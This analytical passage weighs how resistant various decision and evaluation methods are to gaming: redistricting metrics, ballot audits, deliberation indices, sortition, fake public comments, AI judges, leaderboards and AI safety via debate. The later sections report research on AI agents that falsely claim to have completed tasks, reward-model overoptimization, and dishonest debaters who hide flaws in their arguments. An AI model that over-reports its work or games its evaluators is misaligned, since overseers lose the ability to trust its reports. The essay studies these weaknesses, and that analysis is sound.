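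This happens because the score measures what would happen in a tied election. If A lost 20 points in every district, it would have half the vote but still win three of the four seats under Map 1. Under Map 2, each party would win one seat and tie in the other two. If A gets about 70% at every election, drawing a map that would be perfectly fair in a tie does it little harm. A defender of the formula could reasonably say that it measures symmetry and was never meant to guarantee B a share of the seats.

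In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) use elementary algebra to show that partisan symmetry scores have surprising properties. They tested the scores on recent voting patterns in Utah, Texas and North Carolina and found problems in all three states. They conclude that the mean-median score and related measures, including the broader partisan symmetry standard, should raise "major concerns".

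Another approach is to compare a district map with many maps that a computer has drawn without regard to party, but within the usual legal requirements, such as equal population and connected districts. Analysts apply real votes to each map and count the seats each party would have won. In *Evaluating Partisan Gerrymandering in Wisconsin*, Herschlag, Ravier and Mattingly (2017) used this method on the map Wisconsin drew for its state assembly after the 2010 census. They found it highly gerrymandered, and the finding held across several years and sets of votes.

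Comparing a map with simulated ones accounts for where people live, which the mean-median score does not. Map 2 would look suspicious despite its perfect score if hardly any of the simulated maps gave A all four seats. But if most of them did, because B's voters were spread evenly across the state, A's four seats would be no evidence of cheating.

A party can still game the comparison, but it gains less. If the simulated maps usually give it between five and seven seats out of ten, it can search for a map that gives it seven and defend the result as normal. It can also argue about which requirements the simulated maps should meet, since these determine what counts as normal. The council could use the same method to check the assembly's lottery, by comparing the announced panel with thousands of simulated draws from the same pool.

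### Making opponents share the work

*Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) discusses a different solution, in which both parties help draw the map under rules that set their interests against each other, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. This solution does not rely on limits to the shape of districts or on a neutral mapmaker.

Maxwell Palmer, Benjamin Schneer and Kevin DeLuca apply a similar idea in *A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering* (2024). Their define-combine procedure has two steps for a state that needs N districts:

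1. One party, the definer, divides the state into 2N connected pieces with equal populations.
2. The other party, the combiner, joins neighbouring pieces in pairs to make the N districts.

Suppose parties A and B each have half the vote in a state with four districts, and ignore geography for now. If A draws the map alone, it can pack B's voters into one district, where A gets 20%, and win the other three with 60% each. Under define-combine, A might cut each of those districts in half, giving B six pieces where A has 60% and two where A has 20%. B would then join each 20% piece to a 60% piece, making two districts where A has only 40%. Each party would win two seats.

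A can do better by packing only one piece. If A has 20% in that piece and about 54% in each of the other seven, B can use the packed piece to win only one district, and A still wins three. But A's lead in those three districts is much thinner. A would lose all three to a 5-point swing to B, while under the map that A drew alone it would take a swing of more than 10 points.

Where voters live and the need to keep pieces connected limit what both parties can do, so Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca simulated the procedure with real geographic and electoral data. In their simulations, it greatly reduced the advantage of the party in control and produced less biased maps than one party drawing alone. It did this without a neutral referee or an agreement between the parties. The simulations assume that each side plays to win, but real parties might behave differently.

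The procedure works only while the parties are opponents. If both wanted safe seats for their sitting members, they could use the procedure to draw those seats, and a third party would have no say. The city council could similarly let one entrant prepare the material for a trial and a rival choose which parts to use, but this would fail if the landowning company sponsored both entrants.

### Checking the paper

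Observers have also found a way to rely less on their own judgment. Before the 1986 Philippine election, many people expected President Ferdinand Marcos to falsify the totals. Observers planned to watch the count at a random sample of polling stations and use the results to estimate the national vote, a method now called a quick count. Hyde says it was instrumental in showing that Marcos had lost. A government can dispute an observer's opinion more easily than it can explain why hundreds of local counts contradict the official total.

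A risk-limiting audit does something similar with the ballots themselves. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe it as a way to confirm that a count's machines and procedures identified the correct winners. Officials inspect randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. *Auditing Elections* defines the risk limit as the greatest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a 5% limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count.

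Lindeman and Stark's simplest type of audit is a ballot-polling audit, in which officials only need to read the ballots they draw. Suppose the winner reportedly beat one rival by 55% to 45%. Officials start with the number 1 and multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot they draw for the reported winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the rival. These factors are the reported shares divided by the 50% that each candidate would have in a tie. The audit stops when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 5%. If the election was a tie or the rival won, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

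If the reported result is right, the number tends to grow. For a margin m, its natural logarithm rises by about m²/2 per ballot on average, and it has to reach ln(1/a), where a is the risk limit. The typical sample is therefore about:

2 ln(1/a) / m²

With a margin of 10 points and a risk limit of 5%, this is 2 × 3.0 / 0.01, or about 600 ballots. The figure is almost the same for a city as for a large country. It rises to about 60,000 ballots for a margin of 1 point, so a close local contest may need a full hand count.

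Lindeman and Stark's other type, a comparison audit, checks the machine's reading of each sampled ballot against the paper. It would need only about 60 ballots for the 10-point margin if it found no errors, but the machines have to keep a record of each ballot that officials can match to the paper.

The audit is hard to game because a cheat who changes the machine totals also has to change the paper. Officials should draw the sample only after publishing the results, so that nobody can know which ballots to alter. (Venice elected its doge partly by lot for a similar reason.) Confidence in the audit comes mostly from the mathematics, since Colorado began the first regular statewide audits only in 2017 and probably few people have tried to defeat one.

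The guarantee is also narrow, because a "wrong" outcome means only one that a full hand count of the surviving paper would reverse. If someone stuffs the boxes with false ballots or destroys real ones before the audit, the audit will confirm the false result. *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide from IFES, which helps countries run elections, therefore lists a trustworthy paper trail as a precondition. An audit also can't detect a biased press, a gerrymandered map or a registrar who turned voters away, so Kocharian's 2007 campaign could have passed even a perfect audit.

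The council could audit the parts of a deliberative process that leave records. An auditor could repeat the calculations behind the assembly's lottery, trace a random sample of payments to their source, and check that members received the evidence the organisers said they had sent. These checks would be harder for the company to game than an evaluator's opinion. But an election audit can, if necessary, lead to a full hand count that settles who won, and the council has no equivalent way to settle which entrant reasons best about floods.

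## Can the quality of deliberation be measured in a way that resists gaming?

Political scientists have spent more than twenty years trying to measure how well groups deliberate. Some measures score what people say in a discussion, and others score how the members' opinions fit together afterwards. If either kind resisted gaming, the council could give its entrants a trial question and appoint the one with the best score. But researchers built these measures to study forums whose organisers had little to gain from a high score, so there is almost no evidence on how they perform when somebody tries to game them.

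### Scoring what people say

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced the Discourse Quality Index, or DQI, in 2003. Coders read a transcript, pick out each passage that makes a demand about what should be done, and score it. A demand without a reason gets the lowest mark for justification, and a demand with two complete reasons gets the highest. Coders also record whether the speaker appeals to the common good, shows respect for other groups and for counterarguments, and looks for a compromise.

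Different readers can apply the index consistently. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a seven-dimension version. The paper compares its scores with those from Google's Gemini model and, for a random sample of 108 messages, with human judgment, and reports high agreement.

Consistent coding doesn't show that groups with higher scores reason better. In *How Deliberation Happens* (2023), Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, including André Bächtiger, who helped create the DQI, object that the index measures good procedure without detecting whether people weigh all the relevant considerations. In *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, Bächtiger and Lindell add that researchers have no agreed threshold for high or low quality. The council could therefore use the DQI to rank entrants, but not to decide whether any was good enough.

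A sponsor could probably raise its panel's DQI score with an afternoon of coaching. The landowning company could tell its panel to give two reasons for every demand, mention the whole city, and praise opponents before disagreeing with them. A speaker who followed this advice would score well even if both reasons were false and the panel had settled its answer before the discussion began. This is an inference from how the scoring works, not a documented case.

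Automated scoring would make coaching easier. If the council used a language model to code the transcripts, entrants could run the same model on their own drafts first, as authors can with an AI screening tool.

### Scoring how opinions fit together

Niemeyer and colleagues use a different measure, the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). It is based on a private survey that members take before and after the discussion, not on the discussion itself. Each member sorts 20 to 40 statements about the issue by how strongly they agree, and ranks a few policy options. The idea is that any two members should agree about the options about as much as they agree about the statements.

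Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each rank four statements about floods and four options. Anna ranks the statements 1, 2, 3, 4, Ben ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, and Clara ranks them 4, 3, 2, 1. Anna and Clara also rank the options 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1. Ben ranks the options 3, 1, 4, 2 before the discussion and 2, 1, 4, 3 after it. Nobody else changes anything. For each pair, the researcher calculates one correlation for the statements and one for the options, and takes the gap between them:

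| Pair | Correlation on statements | On options, before | Gap before | On options, after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Anna and Clara | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben and Clara | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The index is then:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average gap

The average gap falls from 0.53 to 0.13, so the DRI rises from −0.07 to 0.73. Anna and Clara still disagree about everything, but Ben now wants roughly what one would expect given his opinions.

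Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) for 19 forums, and it rose in 16 of them. In a citizens' jury on a road through Australia's Daintree rainforest, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only took the surveys. Across all the forums, taking part raised the DRI by about 0.11 on average. This is better evidence than there is for the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), because it links the score to deliberation. But it doesn't show that groups with a higher DRI make better decisions, since people's opinions can be consistent and still wrong.

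A sponsor has several ways to raise this score too:

- **Removing people.** If Ben left before the first survey, the DRI would be 1, because Anna and Clara are perfectly consistent in their disagreement.
- **Supplying the answers.** If every member gave identical answers to both parts of the survey, the DRI would also be 1. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that private surveys give members no social reason to conform, and that consistency also improved among people who still disagreed. Both points are good evidence against ordinary peer pressure, but not against a sponsor who has coached the members.
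- **Choosing the statements.** *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) stresses that the survey has to cover all the participants' considerations and preferences. A sponsor who wrote it could leave out the issues on which its members' views made least sense.

In one forum on climate change, the most sceptical members behaved strategically while decision-makers were present, and left when they realised they wouldn't prevail. The group's score on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) improved after they left, though no sponsor had arranged their departure. Missing answers are also common. In the study of 19 forums, only 387 of the 722 participants had usable surveys.

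Random answers can score well on the Deliberative Reason Index. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated people who filled in the survey without reading it. Groups of 30 averaged 0.39 and groups of 100 averaged 0.68, higher than any of five real forums scored after deliberating. This happens because two correlations near zero are also near each other, so the index counts them as consistent.

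Veri's simulation compares two halves of a group instead of pairs of people, so its figures don't apply directly to the calculation above. With pairs, the score for random answers depends on the length of the survey. It would be roughly 0.1 with 30 statements and 5 options, and about 0.4 with 10 options. A sponsor could therefore look better than a rival just by listing more options, unless the council compared each group with its own earlier score or made everyone use the same survey.

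Veri's correction gives less weight to pairs of correlations that are both below 0.2 in size. It lowers the random scores to 0.13 and −0.09 and barely changes the scores of most real forums. It would not detect coached members, though, because their answers are strongly correlated. The correction matters most when nobody can verify who or what is answering. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) applies the index to language models, which have this problem.

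### Who sets the question and picks the experts

In *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, the Yale political scientist Ian Shapiro (2017) argues that deliberation has a deeper problem than measurement, because people with intense preferences and ample resources can easily hijack deliberative institutions. Deliberation depends on good faith, which no rule can create. Rules that push people towards agreement also give power to whoever is most willing to hold out, such as a stubborn juror when everyone else wants to go home. Giving a forum authority makes it worth hijacking, but a forum without authority is easy to ignore. Shapiro thinks Britain's House of Lords deliberated best after 1911, when it had lost most of its power.

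Most of Shapiro's examples involve elected politicians, who answer to constituents, or rules that require more than a majority. Assembly members chosen by lot don't run for reelection, and a holdout has little leverage if the assembly decides by majority in a secret ballot. Shapiro also considers money a serious threat to elections, so the council would still face that threat under a more competitive system. The council would do better to compare how much influence the landowning company could buy under each arrangement.

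In an assembly, the company would do better to influence the people who set the question, choose the witnesses and write the briefing. Governments usually set the question openly. Ireland's parliament set the topics for the country's 2016–2018 assembly, and the government appointed a judge to chair it. The French government asked its climate convention of 2019–2020 how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels, so the members could debate the means but not the target. In both countries, officials had decided a lot before the members met, though neither case shows a private interest in control.

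The evidence on experts is more reassuring. Niemeyer and colleagues found no sign that experts' framing of an issue explained the changes in DRI, and they cite research suggesting that members are persuaded mostly by one another. In the Daintree case, misleading claims from both developers and environmentalists had polarised people before the jury met, and deliberation weakened that effect. Shapiro would predict the opposite. But these forums had balanced information and neutral facilitators, so they can't show what would happen if the company chose the witnesses.

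Some of the results support Shapiro. When an issue was very complex, forums with more influence over policy tended to have a lower DRI, although the difference was clear only between the most and least influential. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that members behave more strategically when they are close to power. In the Swedish study, people who wanted influence had been put off because they were unlikely to get it. A binding ten-year mandate over flood defences would presumably attract such people.

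### Volunteers who misreport who they are

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually choose its members in two stages. They invite a large random sample of residents, and then a computer program draws the panel from those who volunteer. Some groups volunteer much more than others, so the program has to meet quotas, such as a certain number of seats for each age group. The organisers often have to take volunteers' word for which groups they belong to.

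*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a volunteer can gain by lying. In its example, a climate policy assembly has ten seats. Eight go to people who are more concerned about the climate and two to people who are less concerned, matching their 80% and 20% shares of the population. But of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and only four less. An honest volunteer from the larger group has an 8% chance of a seat (8/96). By claiming to be less concerned, the same person would be one of five people competing for two seats, a 40% chance.

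No program that fills the quotas and treats members of each group equally can prevent this. If five of the company's employees used the trick, they would take an average of 1.1 of the two reserved seats, leaving 0.9 for the four people the quota was meant to help. But those employees would first need invitations. If the company's employees lived in 200 of the city's 200,000 households and the organisers invited 1,000 households, only one household with an employee would be invited on average.

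Some programs reward lying much more than this. A widely used one called Leximin raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow. Suppose half the seats must go to homeowners and half to renters, and half must also go to people on the flood plain and half to people on high ground. Most volunteers own homes on high ground, a few rent there, a few own homes on the plain, and nobody rents on the plain. Homeowners from the plain must then fill all the plain's seats, which uses up the homeowners' seats and leaves homeowners on high ground with no chance of selection.

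If someone falsely claims to rent on the plain, a panel that includes the liar has room for one homeowner from high ground. Leximin is designed to give such homeowners some chance of selection, and it can do so only by choosing the liar, so the liar is certain of a seat.

Flanigan and colleagues tested several selection programs on data from eight real panel selections, simulating volunteers who lied. Under Leximin, lying could still greatly raise a volunteer's chance of selection, even with a very large pool. Under a program that keeps the highest chance of any volunteer as low as possible, the gain from lying shrank quickly as the pool grew, but in every data set at least one volunteer had no chance of selection.

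Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, offer a compromise called Goldilocks. It minimises the sum of two ratios, that of the highest chance of selection to the average and that of the average to the lowest. In most of the real data sets they tried, it came close to the best possible result on both the highest and the lowest chance. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same probability of being chosen. They prove that when the pool is large, this also keeps the gain from lying close to the lowest possible. Their program could handle 78 of 86 real selection problems.

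Recruiting more volunteers reduces the gain from lying, whichever of these newer programs the council uses. In the climate example, doubling the pool without changing its make-up cuts that gain from 32 percentage points to 18, and doubling it again cuts it to 10.

The council could also drop quotas for traits it can't check, such as opinions, but demographic quotas alone may not make the panel's opinions representative. In simulations with one pool of volunteers, *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) found that quotas for demographic traits and party didn't reliably produce panels with a representative level of concern about the issue. Only a quota for concern itself did, and that is the kind of quota people can most easily meet by lying.

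Organisers can also undermine the lottery. In early 2018, Ireland's assembly had to remove seven replacement members because a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of at random. An auditor can catch this by checking how each member was recruited, but nobody can check whether a volunteer is really unconcerned about the climate.

### Participants who do not exist

Open consultations don't choose participants by lottery, so a sponsor can invent participants. In the largest documented case, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

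A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes another 7.7 million to one 19-year-old student. The industry's campaign cost $4.2 million, according to The Republic's *NY AG*, or about 50 cents a comment. At that price, the landowning company's million would buy two million supporters. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of their contractors' fraud, and that three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million. The council should therefore expect a sponsor to be able to deny responsibility.

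Identical wording helped expose earlier campaigns, and language models remove that clue. But the evidence that AI wrote the best-known recent comments is weaker than many headlines suggest. In June 2025, air regulators in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. A consultant had hired CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform. A newspaper report republished by Government Technology said the platform had generated the comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign.

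The regulators contacted 172 of the supposed authors. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. Even if those five were a random sample, the result would be consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of the letters being fake. The Sierra Club, which supported the rejected rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 state and local officials asked for a formal investigation in March 2026.

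Cruder methods also still work. In August 2026, Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a US proposal on retirement savings. The comments appeared to follow five templates, and some carried the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). Bloomberg found nobody who admitted organising them.

For a time, sponsors didn't even need to write comments to raise the count. On Regulations.gov, the US government's website for public comments, anyone could attach a file and claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tried this on one proposal and raised its count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received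 about 164,000. In September 2026, the government removed the question about how many people a submission represented.

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law requires agencies to consider the substance of the arguments in comments, but not how many comments they receive. This offers some protection against gaming, because a thousand copies of a good argument add nothing to the first one. The city could adopt the same rule for its AI forum, but only if the forum's statements didn't depend on how many participants endorsed them.

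### Agreement between opposing groups

Some online systems try to make numbers matter less by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. The system learns from past ratings where each rater and each note stands, and models a rating roughly as:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

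If only one side likes a note, the last term explains most of its support, and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. The estimate rises when both sides like the note, because the last term can't explain that support. X shows the note once the estimate passes a threshold. A thousand extra supporters from one side therefore help a note much less than they would in a simple count.

A sponsor can respond by placing supporters in the opposing group. Suppose the city's forum has two groups of 100 residents and adopts a statement if at least 40% of each group support it. A statement that favours building on the flood plain has 80 supporters in one group and 20 in the other. Adding 40 company accounts to the first group doesn't help, because support in the second stays at 20%. But if those accounts first spend a few weeks voting like the second group, the system will count them as part of it.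 Support there will then rise to 60 out of 140, or 43%, and the statement will be adopted.

Blocking a statement is easier than promoting one, because the statement only has to lose support in one group. If the forum required 70% support in each group, a statement supported by 80 of 100 people in each would pass. Twenty hostile accounts joining either group would reduce its support there to 67% and block it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds the same weakness in simulations of X's system, where 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted.

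Cross-group agreement is still harder to fake than a simple count, because the sponsor has to maintain believable accounts for some time. It would protect better against gaming if the city verified that each account belonged to a different resident. However, it measures only whether both sides find a statement acceptable, and they could easily accept a bland one.

### Comparing whole processes

In May 2023, OpenAI held a contest similar in form to the city's. It offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic processes that could help decide how AI systems should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts on deliberation picked ten, partly for variety in backgrounds and methods, and OpenAI acknowledged that many more were qualified.

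The teams tested their ideas and published their results. In January 2024, OpenAI announced a team to build on the work. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and changed some of its written guidelines in response. But the company kept the final decision, and none of the ten processes received power over it.

The contest is therefore weak evidence about which process reasons best. The committee judged proposals before the teams had run them, and the teams then used different methods and participants, so their results weren't comparable. A team that was good at writing proposals would have had an advantage, as it would in the city's contest. The teams also stood to gain only a modest grant, so power-seeking entrants had little reason to apply. If OpenAI had offered the winner control over its models' behaviour, the committee would have had to judge very different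 applicants with the same selection method.

The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues would give the council a more systematic comparison. Its levels are fairly hard to fake, because an outsider can observe whether a process's decisions bind an authority. But they measure how much power a process has, so an assembly that the company had captured would still be at level 3 if its decisions were binding.

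The framework's thirteen dimensions of quality are more relevant, but also easier to game. A sponsor could prepare a policy on each one, hire a respected facilitator, publish every briefing paper and commission a survey showing that residents accepted the process. Much of this would be useful, and it might force a bad entrant to improve. The dimension for robustness to strategic behaviour is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because the council could hire people to attack each entrant. These people could volunteer under false descriptions, create fake accounts and offer the organisers a biased witness, and the council could count how often they succeeded. Resisting these attacks would show that outsiders can't easily take over the process, but a process controlled by its own sponsor might also pass.

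## Can AI judges and AI debates pick out the better reasoning?

In a trial, the city's four entrants would produce far more material than 19 councillors could read. A language model could read every transcript in an afternoon and apply the same scoring scheme to all of them. But the AI forum also runs on language models, so language models would be judging material that language models helped produce. A sponsor with access to the judging model could use it to score thousands of drafts and keep the highest-scoring one.

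### Training against an AI judge

Developers already use AI judges in this way when they train language models to earn high scores from reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when such scores are pushed too far, using a fixed reward model in place of human raters. As the scores were pushed higher, the quality of the answers, as measured by the fixed model, rose at first and then fell.

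More data brings diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied a simple model in which the qualities of different answers are independent. They proved that with M comparisons, the largest possible gain in true quality grows only with the square root of log M. Doubling the largest gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would therefore take about a trillion (1,000⁴). The formula also closely fitted their experiments with real reward models.

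### What AI judges reward

An AI judge can favour one entrant even if nobody has optimized against it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model can't appear biased just because it writes better answers. The bias appeared with and without a scoring rubric, and telling the models who wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

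A model might favour its own answers because of their style or because it makes the same mistakes when judging as when writing. For example, a model that had learned a false claim about a drug would include the claim in its answer and then mark it as correct. Either cause would be a concern if the council used the forum's own model as the judge.

Choosing a different model as the judge may not be enough to avoid bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that judges favoured a related model in nine of 12 pairings of different models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family. A more capable judge may not help either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models and found that greater capability did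 not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

An AI judge may also have to assess work that it couldn't do well itself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The project's tasks include graphic design and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Like most questions about flood planning, such tasks have no answer key for checking the judge's verdicts.

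AI judges can give more weight to length than to content, which can put people at a disadvantage. Ansari and colleagues describe research by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which AI judges preferred AI-written medical answers to human ones. The preference seemed to depend more on an answer's length and language than on whether the judge could tell that an AI had written it. In one experiment, judges still gave long answers high scores after the researchers paired those answers with unrelated questions. An entrant's own account of its work is also a poor guide to its quality. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that AI research agents achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a recent human method, and warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

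Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to keep a judge from being swayed by an agent's confident report. AI agents handled simulated customer-service requests, and the simulator recorded whether they had really completed them. The researchers then gave a model cases that the judge had got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and had it rewrite the judge's rubric. They tested the new rubric, unchanged, on 62 other cases, 52 of which were failures. The judge passed nine of the failures with the original rubric and six with the new one. In one of the three failures it caught only with the new rubric, an agent had announced a successful booking after the system reported that the payment didn't add up.

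This modest improvement amounts to a third fewer false passes, although the paper calls it roughly half. With either rubric, the judge recognised only two of the ten real successes. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be chance, and a judge that marked every case as a failure would have scored 84%. The agents also weren't trying to satisfy the new rubric, whereas the council's entrants would be. The method also needs checked outcomes, which the council could get for river forecasts but not for decisions about who should pay for a wall.

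### Entering the same contest 27 times

Using human judges doesn't stop entrants from searching for whatever the judges like. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from 2 million contests and found that some companies had privately tested several versions of a model and published only the released version's score. From January to March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

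To test how much an entrant could gain from multiple entries, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a company with many entries can exploit the margin of error. Each copy's score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. If a company entered 27 identical copies with that much uncertainty, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

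LMArena replied that this luck disappears as new users vote. It estimated that the boost after 50 tests and 3,000 votes was about 11 points, enough for a model to win only 51.6% of its contests against an equal. Singh and colleagues had estimated a boost of about 100 points for ten versions, but that came from a simulation in which they chose the spread of scores themselves. Elsewhere they estimated about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena also said that every company could test privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

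New votes correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the model is good at pleasing voters. If the 27 versions differ and the company keeps the most popular one, new voters will probably like it too. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but that holds only if voters prefer better models. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model it had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

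The landowning company would gain from the same kind of rehearsal. If the council offered practice runs with its judge, it could limit each entrant to the same small number of runs and publish every score, following two of Singh and colleagues' recommendations.

### Making rivals look for the flaws

Rivals know where an entrant is weak, but they have a reason to lie if the council gives them a vote. Debate uses their knowledge without giving them a vote. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems defend different answers to a question while a human judge decides who wins. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal relies on the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

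Suppose the forum says that a particular wall would protect the hospital. The expert panel can dispute just one supporting claim, such as the forum's estimate of the river's peak flow. The forum defends that estimate with more detailed claims, and the panel picks one of those. If every claim rests on four others and the debate goes ten levels deep, the full argument has more than a million claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one. If the forum is wrong, at least one claim is false and the panel can lead the judge to it, but if the forum is right, whichever claim the judge checks will hold.

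Irving, Christiano and Amodei described the advantage of debate in terms of computational complexity. With help from a single adviser, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class and includes working out who wins many complex board games.

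They also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them.

The argument holds only if the opponent can find the false claim and wants to expose it, and the judge can recognise it. If the landowning company sponsored both debaters, it could tell one of them not to point out the other's false claim.

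### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument that contains a flaw without knowing where the flaw is. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the flaw. If one of the 200 steps in an argument is false and the opponent has to guess, it has a 0.5% chance of picking the false one. The judge will usually see the challenged step hold up and conclude that the dishonest debater was right.

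In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

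A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose an argument works only if all of its 100 steps are true, and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, so the judge shouldn't accept the conclusion. To get it accepted, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't reliably do if it doesn't know which step is false.

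Some honest arguments would fail in the same way. If every step in the example really had a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion would be 99% certain, but the estimator might be unable to tell 99.99% from 99%. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. If an argument is stable, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. This result applies to debaters that play well, and doesn't show that training would produce them. Arguments about flood planning also may not be stable, because a decision can depend on whether a wall has a 1% or a 0.5% chance of failing each year.

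### What the experiments found

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports the best-known positive result. Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Two AI debaters who had read it argued for different answers, and the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, regardless of which answer was right.

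Much of that gain may have come from seeing evidence in the hidden story. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and other researchers at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer the researchers assign. It also did better than an unaided judge when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, results against an unaided judge were mixed.

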